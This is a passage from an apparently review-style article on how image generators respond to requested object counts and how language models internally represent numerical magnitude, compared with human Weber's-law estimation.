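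For the 2025 version, Testolin and colleagues raised the number of pictures to 100 per condition and added the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX. They counted the objects with a detector tuned on 4,000 pictures they had labelled by hand. None of the generators could reliably draw the requested number. The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* tested Google's Parti, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens. Parti had some ability to draw a requested number, but unusual adjectives in the prompt interfered with it.

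### A test for numbers above ten

When asked for more than ten objects, generators that loosely follow the number and generators that ignore it both almost never produce the exact number. The same-noise test by Yue and Vance distinguishes between them.

The test uses the fact that the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture. Yue and Vance prompt a model for "a photo of twelve cribs" and then, from the same noise, for "a photo of twenty-five cribs". Only the number word has changed, so it must have caused any difference between the pictures. For two requests $c < c'$ that lead to $n(c)$ and $n(c')$ objects, their score is

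$$\text{order} = \Pr\left[\,n(c') > n(c) \;\middle|\; n(c') \neq n(c)\,\right]$$

An order of 1 means that the larger request always gives more objects when the counts differ, and 0.5 means that neither request consistently gives more. Because the two pictures share their noise, effects common to both do not change the order, such as a model always drawing twice as many spoons as requested.

Detectors miss many objects in dense crowds, so Yue and Vance paid people to count 3,088 of the pictures by clicking on each object, without showing them the request. Two people counted each picture. If they disagreed, a third person counted it, and the researchers used the median. The first two counts agreed on 50% to 82% of the generated pictures, depending on the study, although people counted clean test pictures with a known number of objects almost perfectly.

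An order of 0.75, say, means little without a reference, so Yue and Vance simulated what they call a loose estimator. When the request is $c$, it draws

$$n = \mathrm{round}\!\left(c\,e^{sz}\right)$$

objects, where $z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and $s$ is 0.30 or 0.45. For a request of twenty, about two thirds of its counts lie between 15 and 27 with the smaller $s$, and between 13 and 31 with the larger. It is exact only 5% to 7% of the time on requests from 12 to 30.

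The researchers then added simulated counting mistakes to these numbers, using a statistical model of the paid counters' errors, so that the estimator's results would include the same kind of counting error as the real generators' results. The estimator's order was 0.72 to 0.80 on requests from 12 to 25. A generator's effective scatter is the value of $s$ at which the estimator would have the same order as the generator. Above ten, Yue and Vance count a range of requests as within a generator's reach if the generator's effective scatter there is at most 0.45.

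### How far five models follow the number

They tested five open models: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), FLUX.1-dev and the newer FLUX.2 klein, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. The results in the table are based on people's counts of 16 kinds of object.

| Model | Order, requests 2–8 | Order, requests 12–25 | Order, pairs with 30 | Effective scatter, 12–25 | Exact, 12–30 |
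|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.17 | above 3 | 0% |
| SD3.5-M | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.55 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 21% |

All five respond to the number when it is small. Between 12 and 25, FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M no longer do so in a consistent direction, while FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image still do, about as well as the loose estimator. SDXL falls in between. The median number of objects shows the same division:

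| Model | 12 requested | 16 requested | 20 requested | 25 requested | 30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SD3.5-M | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL | 14 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 12 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 12 | 12 | 15.5 | 16 | 15 |

The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 kinds of object, with one starting noise for each. The 95% interval for the effective scatter runs from 0.24 to 0.89 for FLUX.2 klein and from 0.17 to 0.68 for Qwen-Image, so the true value for either model could be outside the limit of 0.45. The difference between the two groups of models is more certain, since FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image each had a significantly higher order than both SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev on the same objects.

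The evidence that SD3.5-M does not follow large numbers is also stronger than a failure to detect an effect. Yue and Vance tested it with 64 kinds of object, nine requested numbers from 12 to 30 and two starting noises, and counted the objects with SAM 3, an object detector. The order was 0.50, and the data rule out anything above 0.54 at the 5% level. With the same detector errors, the loose estimator would reach between 0.64 and 0.73.

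How far the count keeps rising with the request depends on the objects as well as the model. When Yue and Vance asked SDXL for other kinds of object, chosen because the detector could easily pick out each one, its order score for requests between 12 and 25 rose to 0.78. It drew far too many objects, but its median count still grew with the request, from 33 when they requested 25 to 43.5 when they requested 30.

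### Log-normal scatter and Weber's law

The loose estimator obeys Weber's law by construction. Before rounding, the number it draws has a log-normal distribution, with mean and standard deviation

$$\mu = c\,e^{s^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \mu\,\sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}$$

The CV is therefore $\sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}$ for every requested number, which is scalar variability. The logarithm of the drawn number has a constant standard deviation, $s$, so this is also the logarithmic model of the mental number line.

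Converted this way, the effective scatter corresponds to a CV of 0.34 for Qwen-Image and 0.44 for FLUX.2 klein. The adults Revkin and colleagues tested had a mean CV of 0.23 when naming large sets, so both generators would be less precise than people.

But these figures do not show that either generator has a constant CV. The conversion assumes a constant CV and asks how large it would have to be to explain the order. A different kind of noise can explain the same order. Suppose that a generator's average is correct and its standard deviation is $1.38\sqrt{c}$, so that its CV falls from 0.40 at 12 objects to 0.28 at 25. This is how often it would draw more objects for the larger request, compared with a log-normal estimator with an $s$ of 0.33:

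| Requests | Constant CV | Square-root noise |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 16 | 73% | 71% |
| 12 and 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 12 and 25 | 94% | 94% |
| 16 and 20 | 68% | 69% |
| 16 and 25 | 83% | 85% |
| 20 and 25 | 68% | 71% |
| Average | 79% | 79% |

Differences of two or three percentage points are far too small to detect with 16 kinds of object for each pair of requests. The order of the two pictures' counts also doesn't reflect any error that both pictures share, so a generator's total scatter may be larger than its effective scatter. A test for scalar variability would have to generate many pictures for each request, each from different noise, and measure how the spread of counts grows with the number requested.

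Some results look unlike an approximate number system, in which noise grows in proportion to the number and can only make larger numbers harder. Qwen-Image drew the exact number in 50% of pictures when the request was for eight objects and in 63% when it was for twelve. It often arranges objects in complete rows and columns, which may explain why it does well at twelve, since twelve objects fit a three-by-four grid. Ten of its 17 exact pictures of 12 to 30 objects were complete grids.

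Image generators sometimes draw fewer objects when asked for thirty than when asked for twenty-five. FLUX.2 klein drew a median of 20 objects for twenty-five but 9 for thirty, and the median was lower at thirty in five of the seven tests that included both requests. Yue and Vance suggest that single number words such as "thirty" are each associated with a particular crowd size. Someone using a mental number line, where thirty lies just beyond twenty-five, draws slightly more objects on average when aiming for thirty, but a network that has learned separately which pictures go with each word could draw fewer.

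### What happens to a large number inside the model

The text encoders, which turn the prompt into vectors, do represent large numbers in order. Yue and Vance trained a linear probe on the output of one of SD3.5-M's encoders, leaving out one number word at a time. The probe correctly ordered a left-out large number relative to the other large numbers 89% of the time, compared with 98% for small numbers.

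The denoising network uses this information much less. Yue and Vance paused SD3.5-M at various points in its first ten steps and compared how much the predicted direction changed with different prompts. Replacing "two" with "four" changed it 2.8 times as much as replacing "two" with the digit "2". Replacing "twelve" with "twenty-five" changed it only 1.3 times as much as replacing "twelve" with "12". Replacing "twenty" with "thirty" changed it less than a change in spelling did.

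To find out when the number word matters during image generation, the researchers briefly swapped it for another. For example, the prompt might start as "a photo of two cribs", switch to "four" for five of the 40 steps, and then switch back. In SD3.5-M, swapping in a small number word moved the count towards that number only during about the first ten steps. Swapping in a large number word during the first five steps changed 64% of counts, but only 46% of those changes were towards the new number. Writing the original number in digits during the same steps changed almost as many counts.

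Large numbers act early in the other models too, where they have a direction at all. In FLUX.2 klein, using the other number for the first 12 of 50 steps had the same effect as using it throughout. In SDXL the first ten of 40 steps were enough. (These are SAM 3's counts. Other detectors, which miss many of FLUX.2 klein's small objects, disagreed about the direction in that model.)

The requested number therefore affects the picture while its composition is forming. SD3.5-M generates a picture in 40 steps, and a rough outline of the final picture is usually in place by the third, with a correlation of 0.9 at coarse scale. The number of objects takes longer to settle. By the tenth step, the estimated picture had about the same count as the final one in 47% of cases for requests for four objects, but only 28% for requests for twenty-five.

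Yue and Vance tried to strengthen the large numbers by exaggerating the difference between the predictions for "twelve" and "twenty-five", but this did not put the counts in order. They also added the difference between the predictions for "four" and "two" to a request for twelve. If the network had a general direction for "more", this should have increased the count, but the median fell from 8 objects to 4. The difference apparently pointed towards small sets rather than upwards along a scale shared by small and large numbers.

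Lack of room does not explain the limit. SD3.5-M draws smaller objects as the requested number rises to about ten, but beyond that a typical object covers 6% to 11% of the picture whatever the request. Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, but the median number of objects rose only slightly, to nine or ten, and still did not increase with the request. The model can also draw larger crowds. After the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures of crowds with randomly shuffled number words, it drew about 35 objects for most requests from 12 to 25.

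### What the starting noise fixes

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the starting noise matters more than the number in the prompt. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 synthetic pictures, each with 1 to 50 copies of a black line drawing scattered over a grey background. They then paired each of 100 starting noises with the same 3,000 prompts, which combined 50 numbers, 30 kinds of object and two wordings.

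When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, many noises produced one particular count far more often than others. One noise most often produced 23 objects and another 40. These were also the two noises' most frequent counts in a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 100,000 pictures. The strength of this tendency varied between noises.

Objects also appeared in similar places when the noise was the same. For one noise, Zhao and colleagues grouped the pictures by the number of objects drawn and found the typical positions in each group. From one number to the next, usually more than 90% of the positions stayed almost unchanged, and the additional object appeared in a new one. They describe the noise as fixing a layout of possible places and the text as determining what appears in them.

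However, Zhao and colleagues' own scores show that the requested number still strongly affects the count. Without help from the noise, the fine-tuned model was off by an average of 0.2 objects for requests below 10, 2.0 for requests from 10 to 19, 3.4 from 20 to 29 and 7.6 from 30 to 50. It could not be this close across the whole range if the noise alone determined the count. The preferred counts they highlight come from requests of 30 and above, where the errors are largest.

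Those errors are also the closest any of these generators comes to human estimation. They average about 14% of the requested number for requests in the teens and twenties, and 19% from 30 upwards. If the errors were entirely random spread around the right number, the CV for the teens and twenties would be about 0.17, close to a person's. But average error combines random spread with consistent undercounting, and the figures come only from pictures of rabbits, generated after training in which every number was equally common.

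Yue and Vance measured the noise's effect on layout separately from its effect on the count. In SD3.5-M, they changed one factor at a time and measured the change in the number of objects, $n$, as the average absolute difference in $\log(1+n)$. A value of 0.5 means that the count typically changes by a factor of about 1.6. They measured how well the layout was preserved by shrinking the two images to 24 by 24 greyscale pixels and correlating them.

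One of the changes replaced only the fine detail of the starting noise. Noise is a sum of slow and rapid variations across the picture. The researchers kept the variations with up to eight cycles across the picture and took the faster ones, which made up 98% of the variance, from another noise sample.

| Change | Layout kept, requests 12–30 | Change in count, requests 2–8 | Change in count, requests 12–30 |
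|---|---|---|---|
| A different number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| A different starting noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| New fine detail in the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

When the requested number is small, changing it affects the count far more than anything else does. When it is large, changing it affects the count about as much as changing the noise or the spelling. The composition stays much the same unless all the noise is replaced. Replacing only the fine detail of the noise preserves the layout as well as changing the number does, but still changes the count two thirds as much. People's counts of 16 kinds of object gave nearly the same ratio, 0.69, though the interval was wide (0.38 to 1.20). So in this model, the coarse part of the noise determines where the large light and dark areas go, but not how many objects fill them.

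### How far the two findings conflict

The two studies agree that the starting noise fixes the layout but disagree on whether the layout also fixes the number of objects. Much of that disagreement probably comes from differences between their models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on pictures of identical, non-overlapping objects on a plain background. In such pictures, the layout practically determines the count, because each place holds one object. In a photograph-like picture of a pile of coils, the same dark area can contain three coils or five. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training made their model depend more on the noise.

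The studies also differed in their range of objects. Yue and Vance found that 66% of the variance in SD3.5-M's large counts came from the kind of object, 8% from the starting noise and 0.2% from the requested number. Zhao and colleagues' objects all had the same drawing style and shrank to fit the picture, so the kind of object could explain much less of the variance, and the noise more.

Both groups studied how the starting noise affects FLUX.1-dev, and without fine-tuning this model does not behave as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts. If the noise set the count, changing the requested number from twelve to twenty-five with the same noise should affect the count less than changing the noise. When people counted the objects, changing the request had 1.64 times as much effect (interval 1.13 to 2.52), although not in a reliable direction. The conclusion that noise determines number is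 therefore well supported for large requests in a model trained on synthetic counts, but not for the models people normally use. Neither group ran its test on the other's version of the model, which would show whether fine-tuning causes the difference.

### Writing a layout into the noise

Both groups found that a generator draws large numbers of objects far more accurately if the starting noise already marks a place for each one. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a program chooses a separate box for each object and alters the noise inside it. The program can add a smooth bump to each box, put the same sample of noise in every box, or scale the noise down to a tenth of its strength. The team fine-tuned a separate model with each kind of altered noise.

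| Objects requested | Ordinary noise | Smooth bumps | Same sample in every box | Scaled-down noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% | 87.8% |
| 10–19 | 19.0% | 62.0% | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| 20–29 | 3.0% | 30.0% | 87.6% | 96.2% |
| 30–50 | 3.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 75.0% |
| All | 20.0% | 39.2% | 81.0% | 85.3% |

When Zhao and colleagues extended the range to 100 objects, changing the noise raised the share of pictures with exactly the requested number from 9.2% to 53.8%. On more natural scenes of two to six objects, smooth bumps in the noise raised it from 74.8% to 86.3%. Stronger changes to the noise made the counts more accurate but the pictures less natural.

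Other remedies did much less. Describing every object separately in the prompt brought exact counts on the line drawings to only 25.8%. Concentrating the training on the noisiest stages, when the layout forms, brought them to 25.0%, and using the same noise for a whole batch of training examples added 0.4 percentage points. With these methods, the network still had to turn a number into a set of positions. With the boxes, a program sets the positions before the network starts, so the 85.3% does not measure the network's own sense of number.

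Yue and Vance got a similar result without fine-tuning. They pasted copies of an object into a grid, mixed the grid with a lot of noise and had SD3.5-M generate a picture from the result. By people's counts, the model drew the right number in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. By SAM 3's counts, the number was exact in 52% of pictures when the grid contained the requested object, 35% when it contained another object and 24% when it contained plain ellipses. A prompt that described the grid's rows and columns reached 7%.

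The researchers also gave three models a grid of 12, 20 or 30 objects and asked for a different one of these numbers. The models drew the requested number in at most 3.5% of pictures and usually kept the number in the grid. But when asked for a different object, SD3.5-M repainted most of the grid as that object in 75% of pictures. The test favored the grid's number, because the models started from the grid near the end of the steps in which number words have their effect. But when Yue and Vance started SD3.5-M earlier, from a crowd of about 18 objects, asking for twelve reduced the number of objects in 98% of pictures, while asking for twenty-five increased it in only 18%.

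## How language models encode written numbers

Language models mostly receive numbers in written form, as an image generator does when prompted for twenty-five cribs. How a model encodes the value of "37" is a separate question from how it represents thirty-seven objects it is shown. A numeral has an exact value, so a model could compare numerals perfectly and still misjudge the size of a crowd.

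People also treat numerals somewhat approximately. In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value, such as 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) cites this as the first evidence that the ratio effects of Weber's law extend from sets of objects to symbols. A language model with ratio effects for numerals would therefore resemble people in this respect, but that would not be evidence that it can estimate how many objects are in a set.

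### Value on a compressed scale

Language models split text into tokens before processing it. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B splits each number into single digits. The model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, which each layer then updates using the surrounding text. Researchers try to recover the number from these vectors, and their results depend heavily on the kind of structure they look for.

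Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes on the activations to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the raw values covered too wide a range. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values at every layer. An encoding that is linear in the logarithm is compressed, so this result agrees with findings of logarithmic spacing, although later papers treat it as evidence against them.

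The close correlation is weak evidence of precision. At every layer, fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true number. Because the numbers ranged from tens to billions, even a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.99 would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral 7B uses this information. They took the direction the probe had found and added it to the activations in six middle layers, which should make the sum larger. The sum increased 73% of the time, but not in a controlled way. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

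AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most and doesn't use the numbers' values. They applied it to activations for numbers near powers of ten. Their index compares the steps from one power of ten to the next. It is 1 if the steps are equal, as on a logarithmic scale, and 10 if each step is ten times as long as the last, as on a linear scale. An index below 1 means that the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

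| Model | Index | Rank correlation with true order | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 35% |

All six models are much closer to logarithmic than to linear, though only Mistral is close to a pure logarithm, and Llama 3.1 8B barely keeps the numbers in order. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead looked for the direction that best predicts the value, the index rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. A vector with thousands of entries can hold more than one scale, so searching for the value can reveal a less compressed scale in the same model.

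Some of the compression may come from the length of the numerals. Each power of ten adds one digit, so a code for the number of digits would also have equal steps between powers of ten. To test this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random strings of letters of matching lengths. A single direction explained less of the variance for the letter strings (16% to 24%) than for the numerals, but in Mistral and Pythia the strings were still nearly in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Zhu and colleagues also found that the readings from the first layer mostly reflected how many digits a number had.

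### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that language models' arithmetic mistakes usually do not fall close to the right answer. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum is 833, a language model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, the close errors expected if the model stored each number on a single noisy scale.

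The model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. Weber's law predicts much larger differences in accuracy, since 121 and 122 are less than 1% apart while 121 and 171 are 41% apart.

Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. For a digit $t$, the probe had to predict the point

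$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

which places the ten digits evenly around a circle, with 9 next to 0. On numbers held back from training, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Similar probes for the digits in other bases mostly scored below 20%, and a single circle for the whole number scored below 1%.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model for the number plus zero. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a number close to it in about half. The equivalent edit along a linear direction produced the intended number in under 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the output but probably do not carry all the information. Levy and Geva allow that other codes may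 exist alongside them.

They suggest that a digit code protects against noise. An error of 1% on a continuous scale turns 120 into 121, but the same disturbance is too small to change any digit. If so, a digit code avoids the proportional errors typical of the approximate number system.

### Sums of waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings for 0 to 999 in three families of open models. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe has to identify numbers that were not in its training data. A probe that represents each number as a combination of waves of different lengths recovered the exact number almost every time in nearly all the models. It did better than probes based on the number's value, its logarithm or its binary digits.

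The exception was OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its embeddings hardly fit the wave pattern, yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions, so accurate arithmetic doesn't require the pattern. In Llama 3 1B, however, the pattern did affect accuracy. The probe misread four numbers, and when Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those numbers' embeddings to fit the pattern, errors on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

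The pattern continues inside the models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used wave probes to read numbers from the activations of six models as they processed ordinary sentences about dates, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. The probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The same 63 wave frequencies were the strongest in the number embeddings of all eight models they compared.

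*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the main waves repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and that older kinds of network and even simple word embeddings learn them too. A model can have these waves without a linear classifier being able to separate the numbers by remainder, such as by last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10. That also depends on the training data, the architecture, the optimizer and how the model splits numbers into tokens.

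The wave code and the digit circles overlap, because a wave that repeats every 10 numbers is at the same point for 7, 17 and 27 and so gives the last digit. Neither code compresses large numbers. If a wave with period $T$ places each number on a circle of radius 1, the distance between $m$ and $n$ is

$$2\left|\sin\frac{\pi(m-n)}{T}\right|$$

which depends only on their difference. In a code made of such circles, 5 and 10 are exactly as far apart as 905 and 910, whereas on a logarithmic scale they are about 125 times as far apart. A model can still contain both codes in different directions of its activations, with one direction giving a rough, compressed magnitude and the circles giving the exact digits.

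### Numerals as strings

The numeral "911" can be a quantity or a telephone number, and its spelling also affects how models treat it. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was the edit distance, which is the number of digits one would have to change, add or delete to turn one numeral into the other. The other was

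$$1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

which depends only on the ratio, so 5 and 10 are as far apart as 50 and 100.

| How the prompt presented the numbers | Variance explained by ratio | By edit distance | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain numerals | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as text strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

For plain numerals, replacing the ratio measure with the simple difference lowered the combined figure from 73% to 57%. The ratings therefore depend more on ratio than on difference, as human judgments do. However, a model might give such ratings because it learned from human writing that 900 and 910 are similar, without having a compressed code itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes could recover both kinds of distance from the activations.

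The influence of spelling sometimes leads models to wrong decisions that a person comparing quantities would have no reason to make. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a concentration of 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the more similar numeral over the closer value in 37% of such problems, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o made this mistake in fewer than 1% of either kind.

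Spelling also affects how far apart models represent numbers, with an extra gap where numbers gain a digit. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), six models processed sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20 or from 70 to 130. Logarithmic distance predicted the distances between activations better when Cacioli added a fixed amount for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100. This held at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. There was no such increase at 15 and almost none at 150, where the number of digits stays the same.

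The activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. The number of tokens cannot be the only cause, since Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10 and still shows the larger gap. Cacioli notes a similar effect in people, whose response times when comparing two-digit numbers change abruptly at multiples of ten.

The jump also departs from Weber's law. In five of the six models, the scores for the two possible answers were further apart for pairs on opposite sides of a boundary than for equally spaced pairs on the same side. Cacioli reports that the effect on the fit was 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10. But the numbers from 70 to 130 span less than a doubling, which left little variation for logarithmic distance to explain, so a fixed jump could easily improve the fit.

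### Testing spacing and behaviour together

Weber's law makes predictions about the internal scale and the answers, and Cacioli tested both in the 2026 study of magnitude. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model processed 26 numbers from 1 to 1000, with each number placed in five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged each number's activations over the five sentences, measured the distances between all 325 pairs of numbers, and compared them with the distances predicted by logarithmic and linear spacing.

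Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 layers in the second half of each network. In Llama, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear ones. Cacioli fitted a power function, in which an exponent of 1 means linear spacing and an exponent near 0 means logarithmic spacing, and found an exponent of about 0.01. A third model, Qwen2.5 7B, also had logarithmic spacing, though the fit was weaker.

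Cacioli cautions that the rank correlation cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth, compressed scales. In addition, every number above nine in the set except 15 is a multiple of ten, so a wave that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers is at the same point for nearly all of these numbers. The study could therefore hardly have detected the waves that other groups found, and its result is not evidence against them.

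Cacioli tested behaviour by asking Llama and Qwen which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the quantities, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.36), about the same as a person's. Qwen's was 0.18 (95% interval 0.04 to 1.53).

Llama's answers are less human-like than its Weber fraction suggests. An estimator on a logarithmic scale with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama was right 75% of the time at the smaller ratio and 89% at the larger one. Its accuracy varied much less with the ratio, which would fit a model that usually converts the expressions into exact numbers and sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the numbers' size.

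Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. But it also scored 50% when comparing ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83, because it chose its answer by position. Its failure to follow Weber's law may therefore come from how it handles the question, since its activations have the same logarithmic spacing as Llama's.

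In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found a similar gap between activations and answers. They asked seven open models questions such as whether $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while a linear classifier trained on their activations was right more than 90% of the time for every model.

For single numbers, a linear probe trained on both ordinary numerals and scientific notation predicted the logarithm from one layer of Mistral 7B with a median error of 2.3%. Probes trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, so the two notations may not share a single code.

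Yuchi and colleagues' probes and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, which answered 94% of the questions correctly, both made more errors when the numbers were close. This looks like a ratio effect, but comparing exact digits could also produce it. Distant numbers often differ in how many digits they have, while close numbers may differ only in their second or third digit, so misreading a digit is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

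### Where the logarithmic spacing affects answers

Cacioli also tested whether Llama uses the logarithmic scale to compare numbers. Cacioli used a linear probe for the logarithm to find a direction in the activations, then shifted the activations along it while the model compared two expressions. At layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was closest to logarithmic, the shift had almost no effect and differed little from a random one.

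Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude to compare numbers, and that the clearest structure in the later layers plays no part in the comparison. Patching experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. In Mistral 7B, changing the activations of the numerals affected the sum up to about layer 14, and after layer 20 only the last token of the prompt mattered. If Llama works similarly, it has already used a numeral by the time the numeral's activations are changed in a late layer.

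The direction is also uncertain. The activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. Cacioli checked that the direction agreed with the main axis of variation, but did not try other directions that would fit the numbers equally well. The experiment is good evidence that some magnitude information in the early layers affects the answers, but weaker evidence that the later layers don't use it.

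### Why common numbers might take up more room

Efficient coding offers an explanation for the logarithmic spacing. Suppose an internal scale has limited length and equal noise everywhere. It carries the most information if the model uses every part of it equally often, so each number should get an amount of room proportional to how often it occurs. With $f(n)$ for the position of a number and $p(n)$ for its frequency,

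$$f'(n) \propto p(n), \qquad \text{so if } p(n) \propto \frac{1}{n}, \text{ then } f(n) \propto \ln n.$$

Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, which is slower than $1/n$. With this frequency, the formula gives a scale proportional to $n^{0.23}$ instead of a logarithm. On that scale, the distance from 100 to 1000 would be about 2.8 times the distance from 1 to 10. Cacioli measured an exponent of 0.01, which makes the two distances almost equal, so the models compress numbers more than this calculation predicts.

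Cacioli counts any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 as consistent with roughly logarithmic compression. The extra compression might arise because the model uses the same activations to represent numbers and everything else.

The prediction also depends on what the code is assumed to optimise. In the earlier model from Cheyette's group, proportional error requires frequencies of $1/n^2$, and the frequencies in web text would make the spread grow only as $n^{0.39}$. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which optimises neither quantity directly.

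The argument also depends on limited capacity, and language models have no obvious counterpart to the limited energy and firing rates of neurons. Cacioli suggests that the statistics of text may be enough to produce the logarithmic spacing, but acknowledges that the evidence is a correlation. In a control experiment, nouns as common as the 26 numbers did not have the same ordered spacing, so frequency alone does not produce it.

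A stronger test would change how often numbers occur in the training text, as Testolin's group did with the training pictures of small vision networks, and measure whether the spacing changes.

### Does the spread have to grow?

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* used the same activations. A number's activations varied slightly less between sentences as the numbers grew, so Cacioli concluded that language models share the spacing of the human scale but lack its noise.

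For each model, the table gives the exponent relating spread to the size of the number, using three measures of spread. The first covers all dimensions of the activations. The second also covers all dimensions, after removing the average effect of each sentence. The third covers only the main axis along which the numbers vary, which Cacioli calls the magnitude axis.

| Measure of spread | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, base model |
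|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | −0.046 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| All dimensions, sentence effects removed | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.005 |
| Magnitude axis only | −0.189 | −0.210 | −0.085 |

Cacioli's predicted exponent of 1 is right for a linear scale, where Weber's law requires noise to grow in proportion to the number. On a logarithmic scale, the law requires constant noise, so the predicted exponent is 0. Cacioli's earlier results favour the logarithmic scale at every layer tested. With sentence effects removed, the spread falls by only about 5% from 1 to 1000, which is close to the constant noise that Weber's law requires on a logarithmic scale.

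The decline along the magnitude axis is larger, but it is still not the opposite of scalar variability. If a number's position is $x = \ln n$, a small error $\sigma_x$ in position becomes an error of about $n\sigma_x$ in the number itself. If $\sigma_x$ changes as $n^{\gamma}$, then

$$\sigma_n \approx n\,\sigma_x \propto n^{1+\gamma}.$$

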